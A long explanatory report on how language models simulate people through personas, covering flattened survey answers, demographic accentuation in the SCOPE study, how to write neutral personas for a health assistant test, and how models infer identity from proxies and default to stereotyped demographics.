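The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, such as five degrees of political leaning. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five. When answering as nonbinary people, models often wrote about the hardship of having their pronouns ignored. The nonbinary participants' answers were more mixed, and one participant used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve the problem, because its answers became gibberish before they became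 as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues found flattening in the models they tested and attribute it to the way training rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives the best score to a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies. If 60% of a group would answer yes and 40% no, the ideal prediction is 60% yes and 40% no, rather than yes every time. The later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant may be a larger cause, and the researchers suspect it is why the GPT models were especially uniform.

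### Whether survey simulations get group differences right

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* examines whether models get the direction of group differences right. If older Americans support a policy more than younger ones, a simulation should show the same order. On US survey questions, seven open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters got the direction right 57–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers split the real respondents into two halves, the halves agreed on the direction 95% of the time, so an unclear human pattern does not explain the models' errors.

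A model whose answers change more with the persona can simulate people less accurately. In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the more responsive version matched people worse. Much of the problem was overconfidence, and making each version's probabilities less extreme largely removed the difference. This adjustment cannot correct the order of the groups, so a model that wrongly puts the young above the old will still do so.

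The study also tested whether persona effects measured in one experiment hold in another. It used 57 attributes and questions with two possible answers, and measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's. For example, a model might choose A 73% of the time for a persona who likes risk and 50% for one who avoids it. The log odds are then about 1 for the first persona and 0 for the second, so the effect of risk tolerance is about 1.

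The researchers compared the effects in each model before and after its assistant training. In OLMo-3, the first stage of this training strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. In 40 of 42 attempts to predict such changes in one model from those in another, the predictions were less accurate than assuming that training had scaled every effect in the target model by the same factor. Patterns from one prompt also became less useful when the researchers reworded it, though changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm. A team that switches models or rewrites its prompt should therefore measure the persona effects again.

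### Whether the simulated people resemble real ones

A simulation can match the real totals for every question even if no simulated person answers the way a real person does. Suppose half of real respondents answer yes to both of two questions and the other half answer no to both. If half of the simulated people answer yes only to the first question and the other half answer yes only to the second, each question still gets the correct 50% yes, although no real respondent gave either combination of answers.

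Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure for this problem. They had six language models answer 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. For each combination of attributes, such as women in their thirties, a model produced 100 respondents. The measure treats a person's full set of answers as a point and finds the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. It takes the 95th percentile of these distances, so that it reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst, and divides it by the same figure among real people:

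coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person

A gap of 1 means that the simulated people are as good a match as a second sample of real people.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
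| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models after correcting each question's totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than a procedure that draws each answer at random in the real proportions, independently of the person's other answers. The two statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people whose answers the methods had to match, so they can't replace a language model when a team has no survey data. But the comparison shows that the language models missed links between answers that a simple statistical model can capture.

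Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced simulated respondents who were too typical, which is flattening at the level of whole respondents. On the election survey, the other three models produced respondents whose combinations of answers were unusually far from those of any real respondent.

More capable models helped only slightly. On a subset of the groups in the election survey, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did barely better than independent random answers and worse than the statistical model that links questions. They also moved toward more typical people. Even with 10,000 simulated people per group, the three models tested at that size had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, compared with 1.00 for independent random answers.

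Predictions for individuals have a similar weakness. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with simple predictors based on real survey data, one of which gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. No model beat the best simple predictor on American attitudes, and on values across 63 countries all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models also exaggerated how closely opinions follow demographics, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest.

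### Controls for a persona test

Suppose the health team wants to know whether its model answers factual health questions worse in the role of a wheelchair user. The model gets 84% right without a persona and 78% as a wheelchair user. Before the team blames a stereotype for the six-point loss, it should test some irrelevant personas, such as people with different favorite colors. If these average 80%, having any persona accounts for four of the six points. Colors work better here than names, which are proxies for demographic groups. The team should average several irrelevant personas, because the worst one will exaggerate the general loss.

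The remaining 2-point gap could come from the prompt's wording. The team should write at least three versions of the prompt, changing both the persona instruction and the question format. If the wheelchair-user persona scores 5 points below the irrelevant personas in one version, 2 below in another and 1 above in the third, the average gap is still 2 points, but the evidence for a stereotype is weak. A gap of similar size and in the same direction in all three versions would be more convincing.

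As with asker personas, the team should repeat identical runs, even at temperature zero, where Gupta and colleagues saw scores differ between runs. If two identical runs can differ by two points, a single two-point gap between personas is weak evidence of a real difference. Repetition doesn't replace a larger set of questions, because nine runs of 50 questions give a steadier score on those 50 but don't show how the model would do on others.

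With three wordings and three runs of each, the team's 10,000 prompts would become 90,000. The team could instead test ten pairs of personas that differ in one attribute, such as a wheelchair user and an otherwise identical person who walks. With 50 questions, this would take 9,000 prompts, plus those for the baseline and the irrelevant personas. Any difference in answers within a pair could also be traced to that attribute.

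For opinion questions, these controls show whether a difference is stable. To check whether it also exists among real people, the team needs answers from people in the same groups. It can split these respondents into two halves and compare their answers to estimate how well a perfect simulation could do. It can also compare the model with a simple lookup of each group's most common answers. If the model does no better than the lookup, its role-play adds nothing to the survey data the team already has.

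## Designing neutral personas

When a test shows that a persona detail affects answers when it should not, the health team has to replace that detail with others. If the team only deleted everything that points to a group from "I am a 41-year-old Pakistani woman from Bradford", nothing would remain, and 200 personas treated this way would all describe the same vague person.

### From purpose to wording

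Designing neutral personas starts with a written purpose. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of experiments with synthetic personas, provides a checklist for researchers to state the task, the population, the attributes and the form of the personas. It found that 43% of the studies it reviewed simply targeted the general population, and half of the papers mentioned no sociodemographic attributes in their main text. The health team could write, "We want to know whether the assistant changes its advice when a person's circumstances call for it."

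Next, the team lists candidate attributes, starting from the clinician's notes on which details may change which answers. For the headache question, these might include sleep, medicines, other symptoms and how soon the person could see a doctor. The notes are a better source than an existing persona form, whose fields may reflect habit. The reviewed studies used gender 25 times, age 19 times and race or ethnicity 17 times, but disability only five times.

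The team then keeps only the details relevant to the question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues define relevance separately for each task. A name is irrelevant to a math problem, while a persona's level of education is relevant if the model has to answer as that person. A detail about an asker persona is relevant if changing it would change what a good answer is, and a detail about an assigned persona is relevant if changing it would change the real person's answer.

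No fixed persona text can pass this test for all 50 questions. Night work may be relevant to a question about headaches, but not to whether ibuprofen is an antibiotic. The team can store each persona as a list of details and have a program add only those that the clinician marked as relevant to the question. A purely factual question may have no relevant details, in which case the prompt is the same as the no-persona baseline. A team that wants to test whether the assistant ignores irrelevant details therefore needs a separate set of personas that include them.

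The next step is to remove any protected attributes still on the list. Age and sex often pass the relevance test in medicine, and questions that depend on them need a different design. For the others, the team should ask what information the attribute was meant to give the model. If "72 years old" meant that someone takes several medicines, the persona can list the medicines. If "single mother" meant that someone cannot leave home in the evening, the persona can state that instead.

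The replacements can be goals, knowledge, circumstances or traits. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a study of personas for provoking harmful answers from AI systems, advises writers to describe a situation instead of a group's supposed essence. Its examples include working a night shift, caring for a parent and distrusting institutions after a specific experience. Personality traits need more caution because they can act as proxies for demographic groups. In *The Personality Trap*, models made more of the personas women when the researchers raised the neuroticism scores. "I put off making appointments" is safer than "I am an anxious person", and it gives the assistant something definite to respond to.

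Finally, the team repeats its earlier tests on the new personas. It can also ask a colleague who has not seen the original personas to read the new ones and guess each person's age, sex, origin and religion. If the guesses are clearly better than chance, the new personas still contain proxies for these traits. This check is based on *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), which instructs writers of test scenarios to discard an idea if an attentive reader could easily tell which demographic group it targets.

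### One persona before and after

Suppose a model had expanded the woman in the headache prompt into this persona:

> I am Samina, a 41-year-old Pakistani woman from Bradford. I clean offices at night to support my four children, and my faith gives me strength. I sleep about five hours a day and take ibuprofen most days. I am resilient and don't like to make a fuss.

A neutral version could be:

> I work at night and sleep about five hours a day. I take ibuprofen most days. I can only see a doctor in the late afternoon, and I usually wait to see whether a problem goes away before I book an appointment. I want to know what I can do myself and which signs mean I should not wait.

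| Original detail | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Samina | Remove | The name suggests sex, origin and religion, and no advice depends on it. |
| 41-year-old Pakistani woman | Remove | These words state three protected attributes. |
| From Bradford | Replace with when she can see a doctor | Access to care can affect the advice, while the city may only hint at origin. |
| Cleans offices at night | Shorten to "work at night" | The hours affect sleep, and the job invites assumptions about education and income. |
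| Four children | Remove | The number of children does not affect this question. |
| Faith | Remove | Religion is a protected attribute. |
| Sleep and ibuprofen | Keep | Both may bear on the headaches. |
| Resilient, doesn't make a fuss | Replace with how she decides about appointments | The new wording describes a habit instead of praising her character. |
| No stated goal | Add what she wants to know | The assistant can tailor its answer to a goal. |

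The clinician may disagree with some of these choices. For instance, if fumes could be causing the headaches, the team can add "I use strong cleaning products", which states the exposure without naming the job.

The neutral version is slightly longer than the original and contains new facts. The team should choose these facts itself rather than leave them to a model, and vary them across the dataset. If every night worker in the dataset puts off appointments, the team has created a new stereotype based on working hours.

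The rewrite changes many details at once, so if the assistant answers differently, the team cannot tell which change mattered. They can find out by restoring one original detail at a time. The rewrite also removes the persona's stated origin, so the team can no longer use it to test whether the assistant treats Pakistani users worse than others.

### How SCOPE tested personas without demographics

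*The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the main direct test of such personas. It introduced SCOPE, a method for building personas from real people's answers to a long questionnaire, and tested how well models could simulate those people. Its lead researcher also led *A Tale of Two Identities*, which compared AI personas with people's descriptions of themselves.

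The questionnaire had 141 items and took about two hours. Of 146 participants in the United States, the researchers kept the 124 who finished it and whose answers passed checks for AI-written text. Thirteen items covered demographics, and 37 covered what the researchers call sociodemographic behavior, such as media use and trust in institutions. The rest dealt with personality (30), values (22), everyday habits (13), life and work stories (20) and creativity (6).

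The researchers built several personas for each participant, which differed in how much of this information they contained:

- demographics only
- demographics with narratives, which are the person's own accounts of their life and work
- demographics with personality traits
- a full profile that combines all of these
- a biography that a model wrote from the person's answers
- a profile in which a model filled in missing parts from partial information
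- narratives, traits or both, without demographics

Seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, then answered 72 of the questions, both as each persona and without one. The researchers compared the results with the participants' real answers using accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is the share of answers that match exactly. Correlation measures whether the persona gives high and low ratings where the person does. A persona that rates everything one point too high can have a perfect correlation and an accuracy near zero.

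The paper is unclear about whether the personas included answers to some of the 72 test questions. It describes the full profile as including answers on sociodemographic behavior, which the test also covers, but its example of a full profile leaves them out. Its examples of traits also include ratings of statements about values, another tested subject. With the full profile, GPT-4o matched fewer than half of the answers in every group of questions, so it can hardly have been copying them, but some overlap could still have helped the richer personas.

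### Measuring demographic accentuation

Neither score measures demographic accentuation, the degree to which simulated answers follow demographics more closely than real people's answers do, so the researchers measured it separately.

For each of the 7,626 possible pairs of the 124 participants, the researchers calculated how similar the two people were in their demographics and in their answers. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. Among the real participants the correlation was 0.132, which means that people with similar demographics answered slightly more alike than other people did. Demographic similarity therefore explains about 1.7% of the variation in answer similarity (0.132 squared; the paper gives roughly 1.5%).

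The researchers repeated the calculation with the models' answers in place of the real ones, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the human figure:

demographic accentuation = 100 × (model's correlation − human correlation) ÷ human correlation

When GPT-4o had only demographics, its correlation was 0.266:

100 × (0.266 − 0.132) ÷ 0.132 ≈ 101%

(The rounded correlations give 101.5%, and the paper reports 101.23%.) With traits and narratives only, the correlation was 0.058:

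100 × (0.058 − 0.132) ÷ 0.132 ≈ −56%

A score of zero means that the simulated answers correlate with demographics as strongly as human answers do. At −100%, they would have no relationship with demographics. A score of +101% means that the correlation is about double the human level, which roughly quadruples the share of variation that demographics explain, from 1.7% to 7.1%.

### What happened when the demographics were gone

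The table shows GPT-4o's main results.

| Persona | Correlation with the real person | Accuracy (%) | Demographic accentuation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 20.5 | – |
| Demographics only | 0.624 | 35.1 | +101 |
| Demographics and narratives | 0.642 | 37.7 | +8 |
| Demographics and traits | 0.656 | 38.6 | +75 |
| Full profile | 0.667 | 39.7 | −6 |
| Model-written biography, 1,000–1,500 words | 0.649 | 38.1 | −38 |
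| Narratives only | 0.633 | 37.4 | −65 |
| Traits only | 0.624 | 38.0 | −71 |
| Traits and narratives only | 0.658 | 39.7 | −56 |

Removing demographics eliminated the excess but made the answers depend on demographics too little. Real people's answers depend on their demographics a little, and the non-demographic personas' answers did so less than half as much. The full profile came closest to the human level even though it stated every demographic attribute. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the group label mainly when the prompt gave little other information.

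Adding narratives to the demographics cut accentuation from 101% to 8%, while adding traits reduced it only to 75%. Narratives may have helped more because they describe how a person's background has affected them, whereas personality ratings leave the model to infer this. The study did not test this explanation.

Venkit and colleagues write that personas built from traits and narratives match or exceed the full profile in correlation. For GPT-4o, their correlation was slightly lower, at 0.658 against 0.667, with practically the same accuracy. That loss of 0.009 is small next to the gain of 0.210 over no persona, so "nearly match" would be fair. The percentages also make the overshoot from demographics alone look larger than it is. Demographics alone put GPT-4o's correlation 0.134 above the human level, while traits and narratives put it 0.074 below.

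Small differences in accentuation may not mean much either. The 7,626 pairs are not independent, because they come from only 124 people, each of whom appears in 123 pairs. The gap between +8% and −6% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these scores and +101% is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Results for other models

The pattern varies between models, as their demographic accentuation scores show.

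| Model | Demographics only (%) | Demographics and narratives (%) | Full profile (%) | Traits and narratives only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +101 | +8 | −6 | −56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +116 | +9 | +18 | −40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +54 | −77 | −49 | −75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +56 | −12 | −12 | −76 |

All four models exaggerated demographics when the persona contained nothing else, and all four fell well below the human level when it left demographics out. The persona that came closest to the human level differed by model, so a team cannot expect one design from this study to work for every model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, demographics with narratives came closer than the full profile. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell far below the human level with both, but came much closer with demographics and traits (+9%).

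Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that had a higher correlation when given traits and narratives than when given the full profile, and the difference was 0.003. Its accuracy rose much more, from 25.6% to 33.9%.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.1 scored +108% and Qwen3 +98% with demographics only, so the problem is not confined to older models. DeepSeek R1 scored only +5%. These percentages imply a human correlation of about 0.107 instead of 0.132, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

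These three models' results for personas without demographics have a more serious problem. Each model's accuracy scores for these personas are a constant fraction of GPT-4o's, about 92% for DeepSeek R1, 83% for GPT-5.1 and 57% for Qwen3. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce such exact proportions. The same fractions appear in the scores for profiles that a model completed from partial information, but not in the scores for demographics only or the full profile. It is safer to count only the four models in the table as evidence on non-demographic personas.

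### Differences between racial groups

The correlation between demographic similarity and answer similarity was 0.132 across all human participants, but it differed greatly between groups. It was 0.208 among Black participants, 0.155 among White participants and practically zero among Asian participants. Knowing that two Asian participants had the same age, income and religion therefore did not help predict whether they would answer alike.

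Personas with only demographics raised the correlation in every group the researchers could analyze. For Asian participants, it rose from −0.004 to 0.216. The full profile lowered it to 0.095 for Asian participants and brought it within 0.035 of the human figure for White, Black and Hispanic participants. The overall score doesn't show that the full profile worked less well for Asian participants than for the other three groups. The study had only 18 Asian participants and nine American Indian or Alaska Native participants, so the figures for these groups are rough.

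### What the accentuation score leaves out

Demographic accentuation measures how strongly answers cluster by demographics, not what the answers are. If a model swapped the typical answers of men and women, two people of the same sex would still answer as much alike as before, so the score could stay the same even though the model had every sex difference backwards. A stereotype that the model applied to everyone would not raise the score either. The score also does not measure tone, which was the main problem in many of the personas that mentioned resilience and heritage.

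SCOPE also tested assigned personas that answered survey questions. It did not test whether an assistant gives better advice to a user whose persona omits protected attributes. For the health team, the study supports the idea that detailed personal information can replace a group label, but it does not show how much this would reduce the assistant's stereotyping.

A second experiment used 441 questions from SimBench, a collection of social and behavioral surveys. GPT-4o chose the most common answer of the persona's demographic group 58% of the time with the full profile and 52% with demographics only. Personas from NVIDIA's American dataset scored 50%, or 53% after the researchers added SCOPE details. The researchers write that traits and narratives also beat NVIDIA's personas, but their table of scores does not include those results. A persona that answered like a real but unusual person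 would score lower on this measure, because only the group's most common answer counts.

Richer personas did not help with creative writing. The researchers compared stories written by people with stories generated from personas on variety, originality, complexity and coherence. On the combined measure, where lower scores are closer to human writing, personas with only demographics scored 0.547, those with only narratives 0.576 and those with the full profile 0.601. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a long profile can constrain a story. A developer who needs varied training texts may prefer a short persona, but then has to check it more carefully for stereotypes.

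### Evidence from other simulations

Two other studies from 2026 bear on whether SCOPE's results hold elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also found that models exaggerate the influence of demographics. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers. The models also made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and relying on them would have led a company to target the wrong group in half or more of the cases. These results support SCOPE's account of the problem, but the study did not test whether richer personas reduce it.

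*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested removing demographics from simulations of how people change their beliefs. It found no consistent effect on how closely the models matched real people. Qwen3-32B did significantly worse without demographics, but it improved again when the researchers also removed personality traits. If the details were systematically helping the model, removing more of them should not have improved its results. This is mildly good news for the health team, since it suggests that leaving out demographics often does little harm to accuracy. It also means that adding traits will not reliably make a simulation more accurate.

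### Partly neutral personas in a mental-health test

*VERA-MH*, the test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, is an example of these choices in practice. One model plays the user for up to 30 turns, and a second model then judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and directed the user to human help.

Most of the persona details are ones a clinician would need, such as the level of risk, any history of suicidal thoughts, social isolation, recent triggers, access to care and how readily the person discloses problems. The developers left out race and withheld names but kept financial stress, age and gender. They explain that age affects the language people use, which matters in a test that depends on recognizing what someone means.

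These personas are only partly neutral because they include age and gender, which are protected attributes. The developers acknowledge that the model may still stereotype the people it plays, especially when a persona combines several identities. GPT-5.2 wrote parts of the biographies, which could have introduced new assumptions, although clinicians checked the finished list. The developers did not run a version that included race, so nobody knows how much stereotyping its omission prevented.

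Some of the unrealistic behavior had no obvious connection to demographics. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers had to tell the model to match the persona's language and to end the conversation if it stopped being useful. Neutral personas need this kind of correction too, because a model can portray everyone as the same polite, articulate person.

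### Describing needs instead of groups

A persona can also consist almost entirely of what someone wants from an answer. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) created such personas from pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. They gave a model the question and both answers and asked it what kind of user would prefer one of them. Every persona had the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]."

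To limit stereotyping, the researchers asked for interests, personality and information needs instead of protected attributes. One persona describes a direct user who prefers concise and specific sources, and another describes a logical thinker who likes step-by-step explanations. They report seeing no protected attributes in the results. Of the nine models they tried, the best produced a persona that fit the intended answer 91% of the time, as rated by GPT-4o. Its ratings agreed with those of human judges in 90% of cases.

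The researchers then trained a small Llama model on questions paired with these personas. A judging model rated its answers as better tailored than those of a conventionally trained version in 46% of comparisons, and worse in 27%. Eight students who wrote their own personas also found its answers better tailored, though the difference was clear on only one of the two sets of questions. Useful personalization is therefore possible without demographic descriptions. But the researchers did not compare their personas with demographic ones, so the study does not show that stereotyping fell. The trained model also tended to comply with any request in a persona, including requests for biased or inaccurate text.

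These personas mostly describe how someone likes information presented. The health team could use them to test whether the assistant adapts its style. To test its advice, the team would have to add symptoms and circumstances.

Differences in personas' behavior can reveal that a product serves some people badly, even when the personas belong to no stated group. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), tests with simulated users showed that a car assistant served people poorly if they shared their preferences only when asked. The remedy, whoever those people are, is for the assistant to ask more questions. The health team could compare personas who mention taking ibuprofen unprompted with personas who mention it only when the assistant asks about medicines.

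The same study shows the risk of removing too much from a persona. In a simulated screening of patients for clinical trials, review priorities differed greatly between professional groups when the prompt described the groups (Cramér's V of 0.93) and barely differed when it did not (0.06). The professional's role was relevant to that task, so a team that removed it to make the persona neutral would have lost the effect it wanted to study.

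Deng and colleagues make two further recommendations that also apply to neutral personas. In high-stakes areas, someone from the community a persona depicts should review it or help write it. For example, a night worker could tell the health team whether the late-afternoon appointment in the rewritten persona is realistic. They also recommend regularly reviewing the whole collection to see who is in it, how the personas portray them and who is missing. When the personas state no protected attributes, the team can at least look for missing circumstances, such as having no regular doctor or being unable to afford a prescription.

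## How stereotypes return without protected attributes

The neutral version of the headache persona doesn't mention sex, race or religion, but an assistant can still answer as if it did. Night work, short sleep and a late-afternoon appointment are more common in some groups than in others, so a model can use them as proxies to infer who is asking. When a prompt has no proxies but the task calls for a person, the model defaults to the kind of person it produces most readily. Removing proxies reduces the inference but makes the model rely more on its default.

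### Why deleting an attribute does not remove its influence

A company that uses software to choose which credit card to advertise to each website visitor could try to prevent discrimination by deleting the data on visitors' race or sex. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this "fairness through blindness". It fails if the remaining data contain the same information in another form, which they call redundant encoding. For example, deleting a man's stated sexual preference from his Facebook profile would probably not hide it, because an informal study had predicted men's preferences from those of their male friends. Redundant encoding can lead to discrimination even if nobody at the company knows it exists.

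Their own solution is to define which people count as similar for the task, and then require the system to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how much two people, x and y, differ for the purpose of the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system gives person x each possible outcome, and D is the difference between two such sets.

For the health team, the clinician's notes can define d. If two personas have the same symptoms, medicines and access to care, d is 0, so the assistant should give both the same advice equally often. Suppose it tells one of them to see a doctor 90% of the time and the other 70%. D is then 0.2, which is greater than d and so breaks the rule, whatever caused the difference. Dwork and colleagues count agreeing on d among the most challenging aspects of their approach.

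### How weak clues add up

One detail rarely reveals much, but several together can. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, so the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 9. A persona has three details, which are three, four and two times as common inside the group as outside it. If the details are independent of one another both inside and outside the group, the odds are multiplied by each factor in turn:

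(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ÷ 9

Odds of 24 to 9 correspond to a probability of 24 ÷ 33, or about 73%. The most revealing detail alone would have raised the probability to only 31%.

Details in a persona are seldom independent, so each factor has to be calculated among people who already have the earlier details. If everyone with the second detail also has the third, the third adds no information, and its factor falls from 2 to 1. The odds are then 12 to 9, or 57%. Dependence can also make a guess more confident. For example, two hobbies may each be popular both inside and outside the group, while few people outside it have both. If this raises the third factor to 5, the odds become 60 to 9, or 87%.

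Even if the 73% estimate is correct, 27% of the people with these details are outside the group, and a model that writes as if it were certain will misdescribe them. The model may also get the factors wrong, since it learns them from text and not from population statistics. If it treats the third detail as ten times as common in the group when it is only twice as common, the odds rise to 120 to 9, a probability of 93%.

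A single detail, such as a name, can also hint at gender, age and race at once. To isolate one of these attributes, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) varies it while holding the other two constant, and repeats this for five combinations of those two. Real data do not always include the combinations this requires. In the real conversations the study used, no Black participants and nobody aged 55 or over identified as non-binary.

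### Guessing identity from interests

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models infer identity from stereotyped interests. They built 14,000 conversations between a simulated user and three small open models. The conversations covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. After an introduction, the user asked for advice in six rounds, for instance about a favorite food or a hobby. In some conversations every item was stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users, while in others the items were neutral, such as bread.

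The researchers tested what the models had inferred about the user with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no information. For Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian 7.4% of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0% and 24.6%.

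When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After one such conversation, Llama wrote a story about the user visiting a festival of their own culture and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

Even when users introduced themselves as White, if they then discussed items associated with another race, the Gemma probe predicted that race more often than White.

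These conversations were an extreme case, with six stereotypes in a row and little else. A probe shows that information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it in an answer.

Real conversations give a model much weaker clues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large 2026 model, to guess users' attributes from about 7,500 chatbot conversations with people in 75 countries. The table compares its score, roughly the percentage of correct guesses, with the scores from guessing at random and from always choosing the most common group.

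| Attribute | Random guess | Most common group | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 50.0 | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| Gender | 33.3 | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| Marital status | 25.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Religion | 25.0 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Age | 33.3 | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Ethnicity | 25.0 | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| Education | 33.3 | 59.7 | 33.0 |

Kimi beat random guessing on every attribute except education, but it beat the most common group only on gender and English proficiency.

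The researchers also added questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and health to the end of real conversations, and compared the answers of three other models. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342. In the other areas, at most two of 50 yes-or-no answers differed. By contrast, salaries recommended after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

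The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Salary recommendations were lower for users who had talked about job searches and higher for those who had talked about luxury travel. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor than other users with the same symptoms. People in Europe and the Americas discussed pets more often, which helps explain why they got this advice more often.

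A proxy can therefore create a difference between groups even if the model never guesses anyone's group, because the model may be reacting to the pets themselves. This makes the problem harder to fix with an instruction. The researchers told the models not to base advice on any user characteristics, but this helped only with the political questions.

### What models assume when they have little to go on

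*The Personality Trap* shows how much models can differ in the demographics they assign by default. All five models assigned demographics to personas based on the same sets of personality-test answers, so the differences must come from the models. GPT-3.5 made 91% of the personas women, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88%, and GPT-4o only 26%. One of the two Llama models made every persona a White heterosexual man in all ten runs.

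Some defaults were more widely shared. Four of the five models made at least 88% of their personas White, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made 62% White and 35% Asian. The personas were about 30 years old on average and mostly lived in large American cities. None was Muslim or Jewish. The people whose demographics were used to simulate the test answers were about 19 years old on average, and 79% were women.

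The researchers then changed the test answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly changed with GPT-3.5. The researchers know of no evidence that links psychoticism to being non-binary. The scale also measures disregard for convention, and the models' association may come from that more than from aggression. Linking disregard for convention to being non-binary would still be a stereotype.

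Models can also infer a user's demographics from a question alone. *DAIQ* (2025) tested 18 models on questions that contained no demographic clues. The models often inferred attributes anyway, usually choosing socially dominant groups and giving stereotyped reasons. Telling them to abstain when they lacked evidence markedly reduced these inferences. The rates may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because asking a model about a user's attributes invites a guess. However, the study also found that the inferred attributes influenced later answers.

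A model can have a default for one attribute and not for another. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared how open models and human annotators labeled texts. The models matched White and college-educated annotators best, but matched men and women equally well. Most models with assistant training were closest to the youngest annotators, while models without it were generally closest to the oldest.

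### How the default changes with the role

Defaults also depend on what happens to a character. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short stories from five models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. Their 100 prompts described Americans at school, at work or in relationships, without mentioning race, gender or sexuality. Half gave the characters unequal roles, such as a star student who helps a struggling one.

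The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. They split each name among racial groups in proportion to the real people who have that name, so a character called Sarah counted as about 75% White. In the stories without unequal roles, 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and setting. Every other racial group was underrepresented compared with the US population.

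Unequal roles changed who appeared. The table shows how often five names occurred in the classroom stories.

| Name | No unequal roles | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was about 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star. In one story she had recently moved from Mexico, and John had to tutor her in Spanish, her native language.

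The direction of the study's largest ratios is more reliable than their size. The researchers report that in Claude 2.0's stories, Latino students were about 1,309 times as likely to be cast in the struggling role as in the star role. When a group is almost never the star, a few more stories in which it is can change the ratio greatly. The work first appeared as *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), and all five models are now several generations old.

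The finding still matters for neutral personas, which often describe people who need help. A model may infer different demographics for a persona who cannot afford a prescription than for one who asks about vitamins for a marathon, although neither description states any.

### Invented details about the user

Sun and colleagues had 12 models write about 150 personas, each described by three facts. Fifty personas fit common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 50 defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Unsupported claims made up 44.8% of what the models wrote about the stereotypical personas and 37.0% for the others. The gap appeared in all 12 models, so models seem to add more unsupported claims when the facts fit a stereotype.

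Stereotyping also varied with the kind of text. Stereotypes made up 20% of the claims in descriptions of the person's apartment, but under 5% in dating profiles, where the models could use the stated hobbies. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the judging model found errors in no more than 5% of the inferences. The models can evidently be more careful when assessing evidence than when writing something personal.

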